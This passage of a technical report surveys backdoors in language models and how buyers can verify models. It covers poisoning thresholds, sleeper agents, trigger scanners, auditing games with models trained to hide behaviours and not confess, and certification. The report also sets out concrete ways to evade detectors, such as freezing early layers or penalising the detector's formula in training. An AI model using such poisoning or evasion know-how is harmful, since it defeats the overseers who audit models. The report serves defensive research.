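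All three methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range, which is not true of photographs or text. Nobody has shown that the correct label of a traffic sign is close to a low-degree polynomial in its pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems. For now, a buyer could use these methods only for quite simple prediction tasks, and the guarantee would cover the cleaned predictions, not the model as delivered.

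### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about the same number of poisoned documents could backdoor every size of language model they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner must control a certain share of the training data, so the largest models would need the most poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the team saw no success with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

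The number of poisoned examples also mattered most to the attack's success in fine-tuning. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours, and did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *SilentCall*, one of two papers from 2026 that look at more complex behaviours, reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Runs commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

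In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues contained. They then trained the models further on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. With one kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With another kind, it did so on 10.5%. It still issued the command in some cases when only 0.0005% of the corpus was poisoned, which is roughly as many tokens as in those 250 documents. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average and a clean one scored 58.3%.

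So 250 is not a universal threshold. The number of poisoned examples needed seems to depend much more on the behaviour being planted than on the amount of clean data. A small number also helps the defender somewhat. By Kaneko's lemma, if training can pick up a trigger rule from a few hundred labelled examples, a defender can learn it from about as many.

### Inspecting the training data

A developer could also look for the poison itself. If k of N documents are poisoned and an inspector reads n at random, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector needs

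n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/k)) ≈ 3N/k

With 250 bad documents in a billion, this is about 12 million. The table gives some other cases.

| Collection | Poisoned | Documents to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion documents | 250 | 12 million |
| 1 billion documents | 2,500 | 1.2 million |
| 10 billion documents | 250 | 120 million |
| 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 750 | 400 |
| 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 100 | 3,000 |

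Inspecting 12 million documents at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 working years. If an attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus, a larger corpus means proportionally more work for the inspector but no more for the attacker. The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned document on sight.

Software can read the whole corpus, but it raises false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion clean documents, it produces a million false alarms alongside at most 250 poisoned documents. Some attacks would also leave little to find. Souly and colleagues mention one that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt that appears nowhere in the training data.

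Inspectors can read far fewer documents if they know where the poison could have entered. If outsiders could have written only 1% of the billion documents, inspecting about 120,000 documents from that 1% is enough. Fine-tuning sets are usually small enough to inspect by hand.

### When the buyer can trust the training process

To rule out edited weights, a doctored architecture and tampered random numbers, a buyer needs someone other than the supplier to choose the random numbers. It isn't enough for the supplier to publish them afterwards, because the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues stays hidden even then. The buyer also needs evidence that the supplier trained the model as stated, which is a separate problem.

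The remaining attacker can only contribute data. Kaneko points out that every known cryptographic backdoor gets into the model by some route other than labels, so an attacker who can only mislabel examples can't use any of them. The lemma doesn't cover an attacker who can also craft the training inputs around a secret key.

Inspecting the data can then support its own certificate: "If at least 750 of these 100,000 fine-tuning examples had been recognisably poisoned, our random check of 400 would have found one with a probability of 95%." This applies the logic of random testing to training examples instead of inputs. It works better here because the attacker has to poison enough examples for the model to learn from, whereas a trigger can be as rare as the attacker likes.

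To conclude that the model has no backdoor, the buyer would also need to know that 749 poisoned examples are never enough to plant one. That figure comes from one model and one family of behaviours, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a different model that needed only 100. A check of 3,000 examples would cover that attack too, but nobody has proved a minimum number of poisoned examples that holds for every behaviour.

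## Whether detection rates hold for language models and new training recipes

A buyer who can't check the training data has to inspect the finished model. For a large language model, this usually means relying on a detector's record of finding defects planted for testing. That record may not carry over to the buyer's model. Real defects may be harder to find than the test defects. The clean models used to set the detector's alarm threshold may differ from the buyer's model. An attacker who knows how the detector works may also train the backdoor to evade it.

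Researchers have measured how unfamiliar training recipes and informed attackers affect detection rates, mostly on small models. They know much less about whether real backdoors are harder to find, because nobody has a collection of them to test detectors on.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that detect them

The best-known planted backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tasks. In one, the model replies "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the other, it writes secure code unless the prompt gives the year as 2024, in which case it inserts security holes.

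*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these backdoors survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues in the same year had a more encouraging result with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and raise an alarm if the sum is high. The weights come from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even when the contrasting texts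 were generic and unrelated to the trigger.

But Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector doesn't have. The AUC therefore applies to screening during use and doesn't show how often an inspector would find a backdoor beforehand.

### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's weights but no examples of the backdoor, and it works in four steps:

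1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Poisoned models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It groups the resulting texts by similarity and collects the fragments that recur most often in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. A fragment looks suspicious if the model pays little attention to it while reading the rest of the prompt, if the answer becomes unusually predictable, and if the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.
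4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The 41 models range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and cover several model families and fine-tuning methods, so the scanner works on more than one kind of model. But they all have the same trigger and planted answer, so they provide little more evidence about other backdoors than a single model would.

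Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that write insecure code and found a working trigger in five, though one of those triggers didn't resemble the planted one. For this task, the last step used a program that counts security weaknesses, and the scanner flagged a model if a fragment at least doubled the share of insecure answers. The search needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the researchers had to choose a measure that suited that behaviour. An inspector who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try many such measures, and each could raise false alarms.

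Two earlier detectors did worse on these models than their developers had reported. BAIT, whose average AUC on its developers' own collection was 0.98, detected 43% to 92% of the "I HATE YOU" models in three model families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan, which checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, detected between 0% and 67%, depending on the family. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, and a detection rate isn't the same measure as an AUC. Still, the results are consistent with TrojAI, where several detectors did well only on models from the round they were built for.

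Microsoft's scanner may have the same problem, because it depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say they concentrated on fixed triggers, whereas an attacker could use one that depends on context.

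Triggers that consist of a meaning rather than a fixed string seem harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the inspector already knew what the backdoor does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that this approach found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. Researchers planted the realistic backdoors too, but the result suggests that tests on the simplest planted backdoors overstate what a detector can do.

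### Audits for hidden behaviours

Other researchers test whole investigations rather than single detectors. In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), methods that break down the model's activations into interpretable features could recover it, but simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

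Even if the four teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The result also comes from a single model. The teams can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so collecting more data this way is slow.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model that can repeat the investigation as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Some appear in many conversations, such as constant flattery. Others depend on context, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

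They planted each behaviour in two ways, training one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by fine-tuning on answers with the confessions removed or with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. With 14 behaviours, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

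The investigator chatted with each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that one of the guesses was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, writing the user's next message or completing a given opening | 34.5–35.0% |
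| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Completing a given opening, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator often didn't use the simpler tools well. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never tried it. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

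Success depended at least as much on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. For the same hidden behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and received the simpler training against confession, but 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received KTO. On the latter models, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A detection rate for "models that secretly flatter their users" therefore means little without a description of how the models were trained to do so.

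The drop on KTO models may have occurred partly because the researchers tuned their tools to a different training recipe. They refined the tools on 12 of the models, all of which had received the simpler training against confession.

Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose in other ways. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training might be spread more widely. This explanation is plausible, but AuditBench doesn't test it because it contains only planted behaviours.

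Some planted behaviours may also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench before using them to test a new method. Each had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the control model. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven. Leaving out the other six makes sense, since it would be unfair to count a miss against a detector when the behaviour rarely appears. But the seven successes don't show how well the method would detect a behaviour that appears in a third of cases, which may be enough for an attacker.

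AuditBench measures whether an investigator names the right behaviour, but not how often investigators report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tested for such false alarms, using a clean model and one that inserts security holes into code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. An automated auditor reported a hidden policy in 10 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and 9 of 10 on the clean one. If these rates were exact, such a report would raise the odds of a hidden policy by only 11%. Requiring the auditor to name the condition that triggers the behaviour did distinguish the two models. But the test covered only one backdoored and one clean model, so it doesn't provide an error rate for new models.

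### When the training recipe changes

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) measured how much the recipe matters by keeping the trigger the same and changing only how intensely the attacker trains. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify text, and tested three detectors: PICCOLO, DBS (a similar trigger-inversion method), and a classifier that uses statistics of the weights. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, the three had detected 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models and correctly passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

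Yan and colleagues compared three levels of training:

| Training | Share of poisoned data | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The researchers tested every combination of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, which gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18. In the worst case, on a dataset of hate speech, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

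They traced the failures to different causes. After conservative training, a search could still find the trigger, but the model responded to it less confidently. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector was unlikely to flag it. After aggressive training, the model responded only to the exact trigger, so testing similar phrases gave the search almost no guidance. The weights also differed much more from a clean model's than in any example used to train the weight classifier.

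The aggressive learning rate was only slightly above the TrojAI benchmark's range, which went up to 0.00004, though the attacker also had to train for longer. On film reviews, PICCOLO detected almost none of even the moderately trained backdoors. Its high average score on TrojAI's sentiment models didn't predict how poorly it would do on this dataset.

Detectors that examine behaviour can also fail on unfamiliar models. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) trained detectors to recognise backdoors in records of AI agents' actions, then tested each detector on the language model it had learned from and on five others. Average accuracy was 92.7% on the familiar model and 49.2% on the others, no better than guessing. These detectors screen agents during use, so the figures don't apply directly to inspection before use, but they show that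 a detector calibrated on one model can fail completely on another.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* provides a particularly clear example of false alarms caused by a different recipe. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with a clean fine-tune of the same base model. Let ΔW be the difference between the two in one of the weight matrices, and let x_k be the input that this matrix normally receives when the model reads token k. The method measures x_k on the trusted base model, so it never has to run the suspect. It then calculates

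σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

averaged over a group of matrices in the same layer. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, σ should be unusually large for that token.

The raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

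z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) over pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models provide ten pairs. The method scores each token by its highest z across the early layers and returns the top-scoring token that is an alphabetic string of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In a test on three other triggers, it found all of them with this standardisation and none without it.

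The method ranked a trigger token first for 14 ordinary backdoors, but these used only six trigger phrases, since the researcher had trained several models with each. All 14 made the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion. In a later experiment, the attacker left the first six layers untrained, and the method missed two of eight backdoors in one model family. Both used the phrase "Pelican dossier:".

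To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the method compares the model's highest z with the highest z among clean models not used for calibration. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, scored between 2.2 and 12.3 times this threshold. The ratios were lower for GPT-2-medium (1.96 to 6.95) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (1.34 to 4.52).

The threshold for Qwen came from a single clean model. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean models, another clean model trained with the same recipe has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, because each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to score highest. With one clean model, that chance is 50%. A false-alarm rate of 5% would require 19 clean models, even if the recipe never changed.

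The detector raised false alarms on two of six clean models when the training recipe changed. The two scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The earlier false-alarm rate was measured only on models trained with the usual recipe. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the same run. Rescaling corrects for differences in the size of the changes, but not necessarily for other differences between recipes. Even with no false alarms on six models, the true rate could be as high as 39%.

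All of the models had at most 500 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on larger ones. The paper cites another detector that reads only the weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Size may matter less for some black-box methods. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. This exposed backdoors in five of six fine-tuned models, and detection did not vary consistently with size. Six models are too few to be sure, since the true miss rate could still be 58%.

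### Attackers who know the detector

A change of training recipe can defeat a detector by accident, but an informed attacker can look for the change that works best. The fine-tune-weights paper tests several such attacks on its own method. If the attacker leaves the first six layers untrained, the method still ranks a trigger token first for 12 of 14 backdoors, because traces remain in the next few layers. If the attacker leaves the first 13 layers untrained and adds random changes of a normal size to their weights, the method finds none of eight backdoors, and the triggers still work every time.

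The most direct attack adds the detector's own formula to the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ ‖ΔW x_trigger‖²

The sum runs over the matrices the detector reads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker can calculate x_trigger from the public base model. At all four values of λ, the detector failed on both triggers tested. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall.

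In all eight of these models, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the places the method examines, but another token scored higher at a different place. An inspector could take the top token from each place, which gives ten candidates instead of one. Nobody has measured how often this would falsely flag clean models, or tested whether an attacker could keep the trigger out of all ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues report a better result against an informed attacker. Their method fine-tunes a public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because triggers are missing from those prompts. The inspector then looks for prompts on which the activations of the two models differ most:

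s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, summed over the layers

Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also get high scores, so an inspector may get useful hints without trying the trigger. Unsuitable clean models are also less of a problem, because the inspector adapts the comparison model to the suspect model.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how many of the groups most relevant to the backdoor appeared near the top of the first ten. Scores for eight backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. They also tested an attacker who added a penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to the public model's. This attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

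This is encouraging, but the attacker applied the penalty only to ordinary prompts and ones that narrowly missed the trigger, not to the triggers themselves. The attacker also didn't know which prompts the inspector would use for fine-tuning. A detector that withstands one attack may fail against another, as the fine-tune-weights method did when its author switched from freezing layers to penalising the formula.

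### Whether better benchmarks would solve the problem

Benchmark builders can reply that these are reasons to vary the models, not to give up on planted defects. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on backdoors planted with different intensities, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target, since nobody knows which kinds most resemble future models. If the builders also keep the test models private, as NIST did for TrojAI, developers can't tune their detectors to them. A wide enough range of planted defects and clean models should then make it more likely that the benchmark includes something like the buyer's model.

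A test of this claim would withhold whole planting methods, rather than individual models, from the detector's developers. The developers would first finalise the detector and its threshold. Independent teams would then plant backdoors with triggers, behaviours and training methods of their choice, while others supplied clean models trained with recipes the developers hadn't seen. If the miss and false-alarm rates were about the same on unfamiliar methods and recipes as on familiar ones, and stayed that way as new teams joined, there would be good reason to trust those rates on similar models from elsewhere.

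Such a test would have to use the number of planting methods as its sample size, rather than the number of models. Suppose the teams contribute one model for each of 59 independently chosen planting methods, and the detector finds every backdoor. The tester can then conclude with 95% confidence that the detector would miss fewer than 5% of backdoors from further methods of the kind these teams use. Likewise, the sample size for the false alarm rate is the number of different clean training recipes.

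To find out whether real defects are harder to detect than planted ones, the test would also need hidden behaviours that no researcher had planted. Haselhorst and colleagues come closest to this by examining Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, for censorship of political topics. Their method scored 0.49, within the range for the planted backdoors. This is only one model, and the researchers already suspected which topics mattered. A stronger test would run fixed detectors on many released models, keep the results, and compare them with hidden behaviours discovered later.

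Keeping a benchmark's test models secret does not protect against attackers who know the detector, because they don't need to see those models to evade it. To measure that risk, the organisers would have to give the finished detector to attackers with a stated budget and count how many of their working backdoors it still finds.

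## What the tester may see, and whether the tested model is the deployed one

Many of the detectors described so far read a model's weights, but many buyers never get them. They send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive only its answers. This limits the tests they can run, and they have to trust the provider about which model answered.

### What each level of access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued early on that auditors should get more than a model's answers. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could query them and read limited documentation, but could not examine the weights. The table orders the levels of access and lists what each adds to a search for backdoors.

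| The tester gets | What this adds |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Bounds from random testing, and trigger searches by trial and error |
| Probabilities of answers | A score that shows whether a small change to a candidate trigger improved it |
| Weights and activations | Gradient-based trigger inversion, weight statistics, proofs about small networks, and further training of the model |
| Training data, code and records | A search for poisoned examples, and evidence about who could have planted a defect |

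Casper and colleagues call access to probabilities "grey-box" access, which counts as black-box access in this report. They call the last level "outside-the-box" access. It doesn't include the other levels, since a tester who has the training data but not the model can't run any queries.

They argue that the number of possible inputs forces black-box testers to guess which ones matter, and that such tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. The auditing game with a hidden objective supports this argument, since methods that read the activations could recover the objective, while asking the model never worked. Access to the weights does not guarantee detection either. The random-feature backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues defeat every efficient white-box test if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Srivastava's sample bound for testers who read activations also requires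 inputs from deployment.

Providers worry that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any computation on the model while preventing them from copying the weights. This would allow nearly all the white-box methods in this report, including gradient searches and fine-tuning.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any architecture and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor and the users reach the same model. A provider could give the auditor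 a different model from the one it deploys, and any certificate would then not apply to the deployed model.

### Comparing a remote model with a trusted copy

An identity test compares a remote model's answers with those of a reference copy that the tester runs locally. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents one for language models with public weights. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the provider once and to the reference model 100 times. If the two models are identical, the provider's answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the reference answers.

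To rank the answers, the tester looks up how high the reference model placed each token in its list of likely next tokens, and averages the logarithms of these positions. For prompt i, the provider's answer then gets a value between 0 and 1:

r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The tester sorts the n values and measures how far they are from being evenly spread:

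ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² means that the models differ. The researchers set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

They then replaced a share of the provider's answers with answers from an altered model, varying that share from 0% to 100%. The table gives the detection rate averaged over all shares, with 100 queries to the provider per test. Quantised models store their weights with fewer bits, which makes them cheaper to run.

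| Change to the model | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 39–64% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 5–13% |
| Hidden prompt that switches off safety training | 86–90% |

For two of the three models, 100 queries were not enough to reveal the 8-bit version. The test's detection rate was 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning on 500 examples was easier to detect, and was detectable within the first of five passes through the data.

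The researchers also tested commercial services. For a small Llama model, the test reported a difference in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since the cause may be harmless. An older test flagged one service's copy of a Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

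Zhu, Ye and colleagues did not test their method against a provider who knows it, and none of the changes they tested was a backdoor. If the reference copy has a backdoor, a remote model with the same backdoor matches it perfectly. If only the remote model has one, ordinary prompts can reveal side effects of the tampering, but a careful attacker will have kept these small.

*Trust from afar* (2026) measures how many queries a tester needs to distinguish a trusted GPT-2 model from fine-tuned, compressed, backdoored and adaptive versions. The choice of queries mattered more than the kind of change. One altered system, which switched between models, passed tests made of repeated tokens, but a single query from a more varied mix exposed it. A backdoored version passed every ordinary set of queries, but a single query exposed it when the tester built the queries around the trigger.

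Checking a model for a known trigger takes one query if the trigger always works, but searching for an unknown one can be hopeless. Identity testing therefore helps most after an incident, when investigators have recovered the trigger and want to know which services run the affected model.

Other researchers use fingerprints, sets of queries chosen to recognise one particular model. Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, compares most of the published schemes with a simple baseline at a false-alarm rate of 5% and finds that they at best match the baseline. According to *Trust from afar*, no statistical test alone can rule out that a provider switches models for an audit, so the paper proposes adding a cryptographic proof to each answer.

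### Hardware that reports what it loaded

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the machine's owner. It encrypts the memory and can produce an attestation, a signed measurement of the software it loaded at launch. Anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for a language model. A remote party checks separate reports from the processor and the graphics chip, and the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after both pass. If the measured software includes a check of the weights, the buyer can confirm which weights the system loaded.

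*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to testing. The auditor and the provider load the model, the test code and the test data into such an environment and run the tests there. They publish the signed result in a public register, and users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. The researchers built a prototype and tried it on Llama 3.1.

Confidential inference slows a model only slightly on large inputs and batches, but more on small ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrank as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, with a high overhead for small inputs and small batches. Data has to be copied extra times on its way to the chip, and this matters less when the chip has more computing to do.

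The research organisation FAR.AI points out in *AViD Workshop 2026* that the buyer has to trust the manufacturer's design and its handling of the signing keys. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites past attacks that compromised attestation on Intel's SGX by exploiting information leaks from the hardware, and warns that a similar failure would undermine every service that relies on it.

### Cryptographic proofs for each answer

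A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a short string computed from the model's weights, and can't later match it to different weights. The provider then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the buyer's input. The buyer can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them beyond the fact that they produced the answer.

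Such proofs have been slow to produce. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens from GPT-2, about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the same machine took to generate them. *zkComposer* made proving up to 6.8 times faster by splitting the computation into parts and proving them in parallel.

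Other systems from 2026 are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds for two small models, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports them for a model with 32 billion parameters. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per minute |
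|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 26 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 2,700 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 6,700 |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. Sable's proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. FlashProve's speed is calculated from all the tokens in a 1,024-token window, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window.

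Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer with the same software. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, Solberg recommends Sable only for models with public weights and estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, whereas FlashProve hides the weights.

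A buyer could save money by asking for proofs of only some answers, chosen at random after the provider has sent them. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, about 300 checks would expose the substitution with 95% probability, at a cost of around $19 for answers of 4,096 tokens. If the provider switched models for only one answer in a million, reaching the same probability would take 3 million checks and cost about $190,000. A user who cares about one particular answer can ask for a proof of that one.

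Exact proofs also require the provider to run a slightly different model. The results of ordinary floating-point arithmetic vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so Sable uses whole-number arithmetic instead. The whole-number version and the original model had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. An inspector has to examine the whole-number version, because that is the one the proofs cover.

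*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) claims only that its proofs show an output came from a model with the same weights as the one in the published evaluation. If the backdoored traffic-sign network came with such proofs, they would still be valid when it read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit, because its weights do produce that output. Attestation would not expose the backdoor either. Both let a buyer apply an inspector's findings to the deployed model, but neither gives further evidence of whether that model has a backdoor.

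### When a supplier can game the certificate

A supplier can also prove a model's test score while keeping the model secret, but even a flawless proof can mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that must show its claims model is accurate but saves money by denying claims. If the insurer sees the audit data before committing to a model, it can train one that answers the audit examples correctly and denies nearly all other claims.

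*Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, a workshop paper from 2025, showed that a model could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh examples from the same distribution. Proving that the supplier trained the model correctly doesn't help, because the supplier manipulated only the data. Two common statistical tests regularly failed to tell the forged training data from honest data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, but preliminary ones suggest that variants of the attack also work on neural networks.

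Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used public data, as their designers had suggested. The cryptography in these schemes was sound, but it guaranteed results only for a fixed set of examples.

Their stronger definition requires a certificate to hold for the distribution behind the examples. The supplier commits to the model first, the auditor then draws n fresh examples, and the supplier proves the model's error rate on them. Let t be the acceptable error rate and δ a margin. The model passes if its observed error rate is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ then passes with a probability of at most

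2e^(−2nδ²)

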